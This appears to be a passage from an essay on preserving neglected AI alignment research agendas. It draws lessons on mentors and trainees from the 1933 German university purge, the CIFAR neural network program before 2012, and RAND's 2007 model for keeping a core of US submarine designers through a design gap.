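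If they are right, a handful of mentors could keep more of an agenda going than before and still fail to train successors. Junior researchers have traditionally started by reproducing results, fixing code and running other people's experiments. Agents are best at these tasks and cost $4 an hour, so employers have little reason to give the work to a person. But trainees also learn from this work which results to trust and why promising ideas fail. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, and it probably is. But if newer researchers used to attend, they have also lost some regular contact with experienced colleagues.

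Automation could also speed up training by shortening the wait for feedback. If agents cut a four-month project to two months, a trainee would learn six times a year instead of three whether a problem had been worth choosing, provided that the trainee had chosen it and could discuss the outcome with someone experienced. Chen did the August experiment as a fellow in Anthropic's training program, so at least one trainee has used agents to run a far larger project than one person could have managed alone. It is not known whether trainees who work with agents become independent sooner. A funder keeping a neglected agenda alive may have to pay trainees for work that agents could do more cheaply, so that the agenda has another mentor in five years.

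Relying on agents is also risky because they may be weak or unavailable when a slow agenda comes back into demand. If demand returns because AI progress has slowed, the agents will be weaker than expected. If companies slow down deliberately, capable agents may exist but be unavailable to outsiders for this kind of work. Outsiders have already faced this problem on a small scale. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

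## German universities after 1933: what the loss of mentors did

If AI agents can't replace experienced researchers, or aren't available when an agenda comes back into demand, it matters how much damage losing a mentor does and for how long. Alignment offers little evidence on this. Mentors often leave agendas that are already in trouble, so if output then falls, nobody can tell whether it would have fallen anyway. A better test would use cases where mentors were lost for reasons unrelated to the prospects of their research. The best-measured such case is the Nazi government's purge of German universities in 1933.

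### The dismissals

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazis took power, the government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal. The law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of them resigned anyway, and the government ended the exemption in 1935. By the end of 1934, about 15% of the country's 7,266 university researchers had lost their posts. The great majority left Germany immediately, and most of the few who stayed died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

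In *Quality Matters* (2010), the economist Fabian Waldinger counted 41 dismissals among 224 mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, or 18%. The dismissed professors were on average seven years younger than those who stayed, and had produced 47% of all 224 professors' recent research, weighted by citations. Of the 33 mathematics departments, 15 lost nobody, while Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors. At a banquet in 1934, the education minister asked David Hilbert, one of the most influential mathematicians of the time, how mathematics in Göttingen was doing now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was really none any more.

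Economists treat these losses almost as an experiment because the government dismissed people for their ancestry or politics. A department's losses therefore depended on whom it had hired and had little to do with where its research was heading. Göttingen lost most of its mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but none of its chemists.

Waldinger compares changes within departments over time, because the departments that lost people were larger and better than average to begin with. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of students who published in a top journal fell from 40% to 20% in a department that lost its best professors, and from 25% to 20% in one that lost nobody. The second department's drop of 5 percentage points is taken as the change that happened everywhere, and the other 15 points of the first department's drop are attributed to the dismissals. This works only if the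 two kinds of department had been following similar trends before 1933, and Waldinger reports several checks indicating that they had.

### Students who lost their professors

Waldinger's first study covers all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university from 1923 to 1938. He wrote long after their careers had ended, so he could see how they had turned out.

He scored each professor by the citations to their papers from between 1925 and 1932, and averaged the scores within each department. A department whose three professors score 6, 2 and 1 has a quality of 3. If it loses the first, its quality falls to 1.5, but if it loses the last, its quality rises to 4. Average quality rose in ten of the 18 departments that lost somebody. The study can therefore distinguish the effect of losing good professors from the effect of losing professors in general.

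Waldinger estimated how much a student gained from being in a department one standard deviation better. (The standard deviation measures how widely a quantity typically varies, in this case the quality of departments.)

| Outcome for the student | Average for all 690 | Gain from a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
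| Later became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Wrote work that others cited at least once | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11.2 | 6.3 |

Each gain is slightly more than half the average. If losses mirror gains, an average student's chance of a full professorship would have fallen from 19% to about 9% when their department fell by one standard deviation. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the dismissals most harmed the careers of students whose supervisors had been highly cited.

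These students were already well into their training when they lost their professors. A doctoral student typically took courses for four or five years and then spent about three on a thesis, so those who finished in 1938 had entered university in about 1930. The estimates therefore cover damage only to students the departments had already recruited, and leave out anyone who chose another subject because the good professors had gone. They also leave out students who quit before finishing, so the true damage was larger if losing a supervisor made students more likely to quit.

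A good supervisor teaches judgement about problems, but also knows editors and writes recommendations that other professors trust. Waldinger expects better universities to provide both skills and contacts, and his estimates combine the two, so they don't show how much of the students' loss came from each. The distinction matters for alignment because a mentor who changes jobs can still recommend a former trainee and may keep talking to them every week. The emigrants could hardly ever keep supervising the students they left behind. A trainee whose mentor moves to another AI company and stays in the field probably loses a good deal less than a Göttingen student did in 1933.

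### Colleagues who stayed

Good researchers might also make the people around them more productive, by commenting on drafts or setting a standard that others try to match. To measure this for *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), Waldinger listed every physicist, chemist and mathematician teaching at a German university between 1925 and 1938, and tracked the publications of those who kept their posts. If local colleagues mattered, scientists in departments that had lost excellent people should have started to publish less than those in other departments.

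Waldinger found no sign that scientists became less productive when their departments lost colleagues. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a theoretical physicist's department. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2012), also reports no local effect.

The study could have missed a real effect, but the most obvious sources of error would have made the harm look larger. Disruption, and perhaps extra teaching, should have reduced the remaining staff's output. Other changes might have hidden the harm, if staff gained a dismissed colleague's laboratory, research money or a better chance of promotion. But the results were similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who mostly had no use for a laboratory. Staff in departments with many dismissals were no more likely to be promoted, and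 the incomplete grant records show no sign that they received extra money. Waldinger also reran the analysis as if the dismissals had happened in 1930, and found no difference in trend between the departments that would later lose people and the rest.

In the 2009 version, scientists who lost a co-author of average quality did become less productive, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The effect appeared only when the pair had published together in the previous four years. Waldinger couldn't test it in mathematics because mathematicians rarely wrote together. He cites a similar finding that present-day life scientists' output fell by 5% to 10% after a co-author died. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention the co-author results, so they deserve a little less confidence than the local ones.

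The two findings are consistent because established scientists often worked with people elsewhere. About 11% of the physicists' papers had a co-author on the staff of a German university, but only 4% had one from the physicist's own university. The physicists also often discussed their research by letter. A later abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* attributes the difference between students and professors to these networks. The local department matters much more to young researchers because they don't yet have professional contacts outside it.

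The finding about local colleagues offers only limited reassurance about a research agenda, and the co-author result is the closer parallel. A mathematician who stayed at Göttingen could still write to colleagues in Hamburg, where the department had lost nobody, but when funders drop an agenda everywhere, the people who remain lose their distant collaborators too. In agent foundations, which may have as few as five mentors, a researcher who loses a regular collaborator might not find another who understands the work.

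### Scientists compared with buildings

The third study, Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), follows the departments themselves for much longer. It compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the bombing of universities during the Second World War, which destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end.

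The comparison is between equal percentages, so a funder deciding whether to pay for a researcher or more computing power would also need to know the price of each. The difference in how long the damage lasted is more useful for planning. By 1980, almost everyone who had been teaching in 1933 had retired or died, so a department that was still behind must have been hiring weaker people than it otherwise would have.

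This is consistent with the earlier finding that the remaining scientists were as productive as before, because a department that loses a scientist loses that scientist's own papers even if nobody else publishes less. In mathematics, the dismissed scientists' papers were nearly half the total by Waldinger's measure. The department then has to find someone who can write equally good papers.

Filling vacant chairs was slow in the 1930s. In November 1934, Max Wien, a physicist in Jena, wrote to the education minister that 17 of 100 chairs were vacant, when normal retirements would have left two or three. The purge itself caused some of the delay, because the government had formally retired many professors and the German states wouldn't pay both a pension and a successor's salary. A post could therefore stay empty until its former holder gave up the pension. Appointments were also slow in general,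 and there weren't enough suitable researchers without a post.

When departments did fill their vacancies, many hired weaker scientists than before. The effect was largest where the government had dismissed a star scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists. Departments lost this attraction in addition to the mentor's own papers and students. An agenda could also lose it if most of its good applicants come because of one mentor. In an article summarising the study, Waldinger suggests that a university or country that wants more research may benefit from spending money to attract high-quality scientists. If so, it is probably also worth spending money to keep the ones it already has.

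The damage to students may also have contributed to the weaker hiring, because some of those who lost their professors in 1933 would otherwise have been strong candidates for chairs in the 1940s and 1950s. This link between the first and third studies is a guess. Departments also hired people from other universities, so the students Göttingen lost would not necessarily have become professors there.

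On this evidence, when an experienced researcher leaves a department, most of the lasting harm comes from its students doing less well and its later hires being weaker. Established colleagues with their own collaborators elsewhere can carry on much as before, so the papers of an agenda's remaining senior staff are a poor guide to its future.

### Departments and whole fields

All three studies compare departments with one another, so it is risky to apply their numbers to a whole agenda. Suppose a talented young mathematician goes to Hamburg instead of Göttingen because the professors he admired at Göttingen have left. Göttingen's output falls and Hamburg's rises, but German mathematics as a whole loses nothing. A comparison between departments would still show damage. Some of the gap that lasted until 1980 may come from such moves, so the loss to the field could have been smaller or shorter.

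The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out whatever harmed every department equally, including much of what the dictatorship did to science. If a funder closes an agenda everywhere, the agenda's students have no unharmed department to join. In 1933 more than four-fifths of the mathematics professors kept their posts, and mathematics was thriving in other countries. An agenda with a dozen mentors and one or two funders could lose most of those mentors within a year, a much more severe shock than German mathematics as a whole suffered.

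Germany lost more than mathematics did, because dismissed mathematicians emigrated and kept working. Richard Courant, dismissed from Göttingen, later founded the mathematical institute at New York University that now bears his name. The government also dismissed John von Neumann, the most cited mathematician in Waldinger's data, who continued his work in the United States. Mathematics still benefited from their research and later students, but the students they had left in Germany gained little from it. The same happened on a tiny scale when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Demski went on teaching newcomers but had no permanent institution for them to join.

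The war affected the later careers of students from every department, so it doesn't obviously invalidate comparisons between departments. But it makes the exact size of the effects hard to apply to peacetime. A student in 1936 also had few ways to replace an exiled supervisor, whereas a trainee today can join an online seminar or apply to a program in another country.

The 47 years between the dismissals and the end of the data shouldn't be read as a forecast for alignment research either. German professors usually held their chairs until retirement, so a weak appointment in 1936 could occupy a post into the 1960s. Alignment organisations can replace people much sooner if good candidates exist. For most plans about AI, the first five or ten years matter more than the following forty, and the dismissals did serious harm in that time. Students suffered within five years of the purge, and departments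 took years to fill most of the vacant posts.

A funder who has to cut an agenda could reduce this harm by paying mentors to supervise their current trainees until their projects end, even if the mentors take on no new trainees. For a mentor with two trainees, that might mean a year or two of part-time salary. Nobody has tested how much this would help, but the German students who lost their professors partway through their studies had no such arrangement.

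## Neural network research before and after 2012: a small group that was kept going

Neural network research is the best-known case in AI of a small group keeping a research agenda going until demand returned. It declined more slowly than German mathematics, which lost many of its best mentors within two years. The field went out of fashion in the 1990s, but a few senior researchers kept working and teaching. After 2012, companies and universities suddenly wanted far more people than they had trained.

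An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's answers to a set of examples get closer to the right ones. For decades the main alternative was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

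### Why the field lost favour

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Neural networks had fallen out of favour twice, as Hinton recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides from about 2017. In the 1960s, symbolic AI displaced networks with a single layer of features. Interest revived in the 1980s with back-propagation, a procedure that works backwards from the network's errors to calculate how each weight should change. It made networks with several layers trainable and led to a few real applications and a lot of hype. Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s, when other machine learning methods did better on the modest amounts of data researchers had.

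Researchers who switched to those other methods were therefore following the evidence. Neural networks needed much more data and computing power than was available at the time, and nobody could be sure that more would help. A funder could drop an alignment agenda for equally good reasons and still be wrong.

### The Canadian program

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a nonprofit that brings together researchers from different universities, made Hinton a fellow in 1987, just after he moved to Toronto. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR in 2004 to start a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About 15 people, including biologists and engineers, made their case at a Vancouver hotel to Mel Silverman, the physician who recommended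 programs for CIFAR to fund, and he noticed that the others went quiet whenever Hinton spoke.

Hinton directed the program until 2013. Its early members included Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. CIFAR's programs generally meet twice a year, and members present unfinished work for the others to criticise. CIFAR pays for travel and gives each fellow a stipend (Mann, 2019, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*).

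CIFAR reportedly gave the group about $10 million over ten years, or $1 million a year. This is plausible given CIFAR's later spending. An evaluation by Canada's innovation department, ISED (2022), implies that CIFAR spent about $13 million a year on research programs between 2016 and 2021. CIFAR supported 18 programs in that period, so the average program cost about $0.7 million a year, or more if they didn't all run at once.

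With 15 members, $1 million a year comes to about $67,000 each, much less than the cost of a professor with a laboratory. Universities paid most of the members' salaries, and other funders paid for much of the research. In ISED's survey, 51 of the 58 members based in Canada also had grants from the national research councils. Hinton credits the science and engineering council as well as CIFAR. The program therefore kept the researchers in contact at a low cost, but their jobs didn't depend on it. If CIFAR had withdrawn, Hinton would still have been a professor with students, whereas agent foundations researchers who live on small grants have no such security.

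It is hard to know how much of the research would have happened without CIFAR. Of the 160 CIFAR members who answered this question in a survey for ISED, 38 said their research wouldn't have happened, and about 100 said it might have, but with some loss of scope, quality or speed. Only 30% of those invited completed the survey, and they had a reason to speak well of their funder. They were also describing research from 2016 onwards in subjects ranging from genetics to public health, so their answers are only a rough guide to what CIFAR's money did for neural networks in 2004.

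The program also taught newcomers, starting with a week-long summer school in Toronto in 2005 for 28 selected participants. In August 2006, Hinton taught at the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2006), where the reading list included a paper by him and three colleagues that was still awaiting publication. A year later, he and Bengio taught deep networks at the *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), also at the University of Toronto, alongside specialists in human vision. A week is too short to train a researcher, but it let students from elsewhere learn the newest methods directly from their inventors.

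### From the 2006 results to ImageNet

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee Whye Teh published a way to train networks with many layers, which back-propagation alone had handled badly. They trained the layers one at a time, each learning to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network together. This gave the group a new result, and CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists the program's first renewal in 2008. Hinton dates the breakthrough in speech recognition, also at Toronto, to 2009.

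The result that convinced most other researchers came in 2012. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, their program missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained their network on over a million labelled images, using two graphics cards made for computer games.

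Their network won the contest with ordinary back-propagation, which worked after a few technical changes, given enough labelled images and computing power. It didn't use the layer-by-layer training of 2006, the group's best-known early result. But the 2006 work had given Hinton's students a reason to keep building deep networks, so they had the skills to use the data and hardware when both became available.

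### How long the new supply took

The core group trained future mentors even while the field was unpopular. Richard Zemel and Brendan Frey, two of Hinton's former doctoral students, were among the senior Canadian members of the 2004 program. Ruslan Salakhutdinov was thinking of leaving AI when he met Hinton in 2004, but stayed after Hinton asked him to help with the new training method. He finished his doctorate under Hinton in 2009 and later supervised students of his own, including Yang Zhilin. The doctorate took him about five years, even though he had an excellent supervisor and had already worked in AI.

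After 2012 the field needed many more people like him. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2013, the first full admissions round after the ImageNet contest, would typically have finished in 2018 or later. In slides from about 2017, Hinton described a "huge demand for well-trained students" and cited a press report that companies were paying new PhDs in deep learning $300,000 to $500,000. Demand was apparently still growing faster than supply five years after the contest.

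The numbers were much larger by the early 2020s. Mila, the institute Bengio founded in Montreal, had about 1,000 students and researchers in 2022. The Vector Institute in Toronto, which Zemel helped to start in 2017, had 502 students in 2023. CIFAR's summer school had over 2,700 alumni by 2024, according to Sandusky. If it took 28 people a year until 2012, it must have averaged about 200 a year after that.

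On these figures, the supply of new researchers became large between six and ten years after the ImageNet result, or 14 to 18 years after the Canadian program began. This is a rough estimate from a few institutions, mostly in one country, and it covers people with research training. Companies could use neural networks sooner because experienced people moved in from elsewhere. Among American LinkedIn users, the shares of researchers and founders both rose after 2012, and the new entrants were mostly experienced workers, particularly those with research backgrounds.

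### Companies hired the mentors

Companies also hired the professors who were training the next generation of researchers. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*, and Facebook hired LeCun to lead its AI laboratory. To measure how such moves affected students, Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities who took a job in industry or founded a company. They found 211 who left between 2004 and 2018, including one in 2004 and 40 each in 2017 and 2018. These are probably undercounts, since a check at four universities found that the search covered only about 71% of their AI professors.

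Companies hired 149 of the 211, and the other 62 founded their own. About a third also kept a university post. The people leaving were increasingly influential. At universities that lost someone, those leaving in a given year accounted for around 5% of their AI colleagues' total citations until 2011, but almost 19% in 2018.

Gofman and Jin then identified 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI companies. For each graduating class, they calculated the share of the university's AI professors who had left in the years before. Like Waldinger, they compared changes within each institution over time, and they also allowed for the ranking of its computer science department.

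About 5% fewer graduates founded AI companies when departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher. Those who did found companies raised about 20% less early funding. The effect was largest when the professors worked on deep learning or came from a top-ten department, and it fell mainly on master's and doctoral students. Departures of untenured professors had no clear effect.

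A standard deviation is a small change here because most universities lost nobody in most years. The average university had seven AI professors, and losing one tenured professor out of seven during a three-year window would be a change of about four standard deviations on the measure used for funding. The headline percentages therefore understate what one departure could do to a small department, although multiplying them by four would be a large extrapolation from the model.

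The timing differs from the German case, in which students suffered when their professors left partway through their training. Gofman and Jin found much weaker effects on the number of founders when professors left in the last three years before graduation. They think these students had already learned a good deal from the professor. Professors who kept a university post may also have gone on teaching.

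Unlike the German professors, these professors chose to leave, so something else could have caused both the departures and the shortage of founders. If a university had been declining, its graduates should also have founded fewer software companies outside AI, but Gofman and Jin found no such effect. Departures also did not reduce the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so the universities were apparently still attracting good applicants but teaching them less. Companies that hired a professor might also have recruited graduates of the same university who would otherwise have founded companies, though Gofman and Jin found little support for this.

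For planning a research workforce, the study's main weakness is that it measured how well graduates did at founding companies, not at research. Learning less about neural networks may make a graduate worse at both. The study also didn't count the people the professors trained in their new jobs, and a company laboratory can be a good place to learn, at least while the company wants the same kind of research.

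Universities then had to spend heavily to keep or replace their mentors. Hinton's slides describe part of the Vector Institute's purpose as "stop the brain drain" and list about $190 million in funding from governments and industry, partly for extra pay to attract and retain researchers. That is 19 times what CIFAR reportedly spent on the neural network program in ten years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Vector has a far broader job that includes training people for local companies. But a funder who waits until an agenda is in demand will have to compete with others for its mentors.

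### The groups nobody remembers

People tell the story of the Canadian program because neural networks succeeded. Other small groups have presumably kept an unpopular idea going for 20 years and achieved nothing, and few people write histories of them. A funder therefore can't use a list of famous revivals to estimate what fraction of preserved agendas succeed.

CIFAR's other programs would be a fairer sample, because CIFAR chose them before anyone knew the results. Mann calls the neural network program CIFAR's most notable success. The people ISED interviewed also praised CIFAR's work on quantum computing and early childhood, but many of them helped run CIFAR or received its money. The evaluation also doesn't compare successful programs with unsuccessful ones. Some of the other programs may have been valuable without being unfashionable.

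Even a low success rate could justify the expense. If one such program in 20 succeeded and each cost $10 million over a decade, each success would cost $200 million on average, plus the salaries universities paid. Neural networks would have been a bargain at that price. But at the same odds, a funder who supports only one alignment agenda would have a 19 in 20 chance of getting nothing.

It would also have been hard to tell in time which kind of group this was. CIFAR had supported Hinton for 17 years before the 2004 program, and the ImageNet result came eight years after that. A funder who reviewed the field in 2000 could reasonably have stopped funding it. The case for continuing was stronger after 2006, when the group had new results that outsiders could test. Signs of progress like these are a better reason to keep funding an agenda than its resemblance to neural networks in 2004.

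### The core, or cheap computing?

Hinton attributes the success of deep networks to large amounts of data, computing power and "a few technical tricks". Back-propagation was decades old, and computer games had made graphics cards cheap. Neural networks probably would not have stayed neglected for long once anyone could train a large one on a home computer. In 2011 a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber, outside the CIFAR program, was already winning image-recognition contests with networks trained on graphics cards.

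The small core of researchers probably affected when the field's growth began and how the first few years went more than it affected the eventual outcome. The three breakthroughs Hinton lists, in speech, images and translation, came from his university and Bengio's. Companies that wanted people to lead their new laboratories could hire Hinton, LeCun and their former students. Without those people, the same growth might have started a few years later, but nobody can measure the delay.

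Most of the later growth relied on people the core group had never taught. For much of the work, newcomers could see from a public score when they were wrong. An engineer could download code and a dataset, train a network and see within days whether the error rate had fallen. Mentors still mattered for advanced work, since Gofman and Jin found harm to students at a time when code, papers and online courses were widely available.

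Experimental alignment agendas with good benchmarks could grow in the same way. Agent foundations has no such benchmarks, so newcomers would depend on the core group for longer, and companies trying to enter the field would be trying to hire the same few mentors.

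## Nuclear submarine designers: a model of how many people to keep through a gap

In 2005 the US Navy asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to calculate the smallest group of submarine designers that could restart the field. A funder faces the same question about a research field and can't answer it from the history of neural networks.

American engineers had been designing nuclear submarines since the early 1950s, often starting one class before they had finished the last. By the mid-2000s they had nearly finished designing the Virginia class of attack submarines, and the Navy didn't plan to start another design for years. The next design would replace the Ohio class of ballistic missile submarines, which would begin to retire in 2029.

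Only Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman's yard at Newport News had designed whole classes of nuclear submarines. Electric Boat listed 639 technical skills that the work requires and judged that nearly 40% take at least five years of experience to develop. Two of the skills, both in simulating fluid flow, take a doctorate and ten years of experience.

### Doing nothing or keeping a core

RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) compares two policies. Under "do nothing", a shipyard cuts its design staff as the work runs out and hires again when the next design begins. Under the other, the yard stops cutting at a chosen level and keeps paying people it won't need until the new design starts. This costs money during the gap, but the yard later has fewer novices to hire and train, and it finishes the design sooner.

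In the base case, the new design starts in 2014 and takes 15 years and 35 million hours of work, similar to the Virginia class's design. RAND worked backwards to the starting date from the Navy's plan to order the first new submarine in 2022. Building it would take seven years, so a 15-year design that ended with construction in 2029 had to start in 2014. Each column of the table assumes that one yard does the whole design.

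| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay under "do nothing" | about 3 years | about 7 years |
| Cheapest number of people to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Extra work-years to pay for during the gap | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Cost of those work-years | $600 million | $900 million |
| Gap plus new design, with the core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design under "do nothing" | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
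| Saving from keeping the core | 10% | 36% |

Electric Boat would finish on time if it kept 800 people through the gap. That total includes staff for whom the yard still has work, as Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007) explain in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*. Electric Boat expected to have work for at least 400 designers and engineers throughout the gap, so it would never be paying more than about 400 people it had no work for.

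Newport News does worse under "do nothing" partly because it was due to finish designing an aircraft carrier in about 2015. Its staff would then shrink further than Electric Boat's, leaving fewer people to rebuild from. The two yards also reported different rates of hiring, learning and leaving.

Keeping too many people is a fairly cheap mistake. Electric Boat's costs would be lowest if it kept about 800, but it could keep about 1,400 before the core cost more than doing nothing. If it kept only about 200, it wouldn't have enough staff for its existing work.

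The savings depend heavily on the assumption that every 1% of delay adds 1% to the cost of the design, which RAND based on only four earlier submarine programs. Under that assumption, a three-year delay to a 15-year design adds 20%. Without that penalty, the cost of doing nothing at Electric Boat falls from $3.9 billion to roughly $3.25 billion, which is less than the cost with a core. At Newport News, the same rough correction reduces the cost from $5.8 billion to about $4 billion, so keeping a core is still cheaper, but only slightly. Keeping a core at Electric Boat therefore saves money only if delay is expensive, as it probably is for a navy whose old submarines are wearing out.

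### How the model works

RAND simulated each yard's workforce by counting workers by skill, age and experience and updating the counts at regular intervals. With one-year steps, the calculation goes like this:

1. Some workers retire, and others leave for other reasons. The second group is the attrition rate.
2. Some of the remaining workers move up to the next level of experience. The share who move up depends on the number of mentors, who are the workers at the top level.
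3. The yard compares its staff with the work due that year, including any backlog. If it has too many people, it lays off the same proportion at every age and level.
4. If it has too few, it hires, within three limits. New hires can't exceed a fixed percentage of the existing workforce. Total staff can't exceed the peak number the design needs, because beyond that point more people don't produce more work. The yard also can't hire ahead of the work.
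5. Workers complete an amount of work that depends on their experience. The yard adds anything unfinished to the next year's work, so a shortage of skilled people turns into a delay.

If age and retirement are left out, the calculation for each level of experience is:

*People at a level next year = (1 − attrition rate) × (people who move up into it + people who stay in it) + hires − layoffs*

The number of mentors limits how many novices can move up each year. RAND gives an example with 2 mentors and 15 novices, in which each mentor can train three novices a year. The mentors can train 6 people in a year, so the promotion rate is 6 out of 15, or 40%. Five mentors would be enough to promote all 15.

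The situation can get worse in the second year. Suppose 3% of workers leave and the yard hires about four people, equal to 25% of its workforce. The six who moved up still need more experience before they can mentor. The yard now has about 19 people in training and slightly fewer than two mentors, and the promotion rate falls to about 31%. Hiring more people would have lowered the rate further.

A real shipyard wouldn't follow all these rules. Union agreements may force it to lay off junior staff first, which protects the mentors but leaves fewer people to succeed them. A manager who expected a new contract might also hire a year early. RAND ruled this out because a yard can't spend money before its budget allows, but the rule makes doing nothing look worse than it would be for an employer that could hire early.

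Other simplifications make doing nothing look better than it is. The model assumes that a yard can always rebuild, however few people it has left, and that staff won't resign and graduates won't stop applying if the industry seems to be dying. RAND considered the loss of experience, some of it perhaps irreplaceable, the biggest risk of doing nothing, but didn't quantify that risk. Much of the data came from the two shipyards, which stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff. RAND checked whether their figures were reasonable by comparing them with those of other yards.

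### How small can the core be?

RAND also ran a simplified version that shows more clearly how the size of the core affects the schedule. It has one skill and a ten-year design that needs 100 workers at its peak. The yard keeps a fixed-size core for at least nine years before the design starts. New workers begin at 50% productivity and reach 100% by their eighth year. Each year, hiring can't exceed 25% of the current workforce, and 3% of workers leave, not counting retirements.

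| Core, as a share of peak staff | Length of the design | Cost of the design |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The lengths and costs are multiples of those for a yard that keeps all 100 people. That yard has the lowest cost, so the cost column evidently doesn't count paying people through the gap as a loss. Unlike the main study's costs, these therefore can't be used to choose the size of the core.

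With a core of 10 people, the ten-year design would take about 17 years, compared with 12 for a core of 25. Compound growth explains much of the difference. At 25% a year, a workforce needs about ten years to grow from 10 people to 100, six years from 25, and three from 50, even if nobody leaves. The design doesn't need all 100 people at the start, so a core of 50 can reach full strength without a visible delay. The model counts in whole years, so there could still be a delay of a few months.

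RAND then varied the assumptions. The cap on growth greatly affected the schedule but barely affected cost. If the workforce could grow by more than 50% a year, the size of the core hardly affected the finishing date. How quickly novices learned mattered mainly for cost, because a yard with slow learners has to pay more people to do the same work. Higher attrition raised costs and delayed the finishing date.

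This suggests that a funder with a small core should first find out how fast that core could grow. A MATS co-director estimates that the number of working alignment researchers grows by 25% a year. That happens to match the cap in this run, but the field may be able to grow faster.

The simplified run switches off the mentor limit, so workers move up on time however few mentors there are. This makes the smallest core look better than it should. Suppose its ten members can each train three juniors, none of whom is ready to mentor yet. At 25% growth, the workforce would reach 40 after about six years, and the mentors would then have all the juniors they could handle. Promotions would slow after that, so the cost, and probably the delay, would be larger than in the table.

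### Planning without knowing the date

The Navy didn't know exactly when it would need a new design, since that depended on how many missile submarines it wanted and how long the old ones lasted. RAND tried starting dates from 2009 to 2018, and the cheapest number of designers for Electric Boat to keep stayed between about 750 and 850. Changing the workload by 30% usually changed that number by about 30%. Less favourable assumptions about hiring, learning and attrition raised it from 800 to 1,000, while more favourable ones lowered it to 650.

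A manager could therefore choose the size of the core without knowing the start date. The total cost is much harder to predict, because each extra year of waiting would cost Electric Boat about $100 million. But doing nothing also gets more expensive as the gap lengthens, since the yard finishes more of its other work and has fewer people left to train recruits. Keeping the core would save Electric Boat around 30% with a 2018 start and 10% with a 2014 start.

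RAND preferred to avoid most of the gap. If the Navy started the design in 2009 and spread the same work over 20 years, the first submarine would still arrive in 2029. The yard would need about half as many people at the peak, and it could move them straight from their current work to the new design. The remaining gap would cost Electric Boat about $50 million instead of $600 million. The total would be lower than for the cheapest 15-year plan, by 17% at Electric Boat and 22% at Newport News.

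A longer design period has its own risks. The Navy would pay for five more years of management and have more time to change its mind about the requirements, and some of the technology might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea. The savings also depend on the slower pace not adding any work.

Splitting the design equally between the yards would preserve the skills in two places, which would protect the Navy if one company left the business. Over 15 years, it would cost 9% more than giving all the work to Electric Boat if the yards worked together perfectly, and 37% more if coordination added 25% to the work.

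### What the core would do all day

Designers who have nothing to design lose their skills even if they stay on the payroll. Both yards told RAND that people who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines started to lose their proficiency at designing new ones, so RAND didn't count support staff as mentors when it modelled rebuilding the workforce.

It considered several kinds of work that could keep designers in practice:

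- They could improve the Virginia class as more submarines were built. This is real engineering with a customer, but upgrades rarely involve the basic shape of the hull or the arrangement of machinery.
- They could design conventional submarines for export, which would use nearly every skill except the nuclear ones. But there were few buyers and several established sellers, and the US government might not let them export sensitive technology.
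- They could design submarines that nobody intended to build. Germany funds a new design every six years, and many never get built. Designers can try riskier ideas this way, but such teams usually have only 25 to 50 members, who never find out from construction or testing what they got wrong.
- They could work on surface ships, as many already did. But the current projects would wind down before 2014, and skills such as making a submarine quiet would get little practice.
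- They could help an ally, most likely Britain, if the two countries' designs came one after the other. The governments would have to agree on which secrets to share.

Even a combination of these projects might not keep people or their skills as well as designing a new submarine would. The projects could occupy specialists in particular systems without giving anyone much practice at integrating a whole submarine, a skill RAND thought was critical to a successful design.

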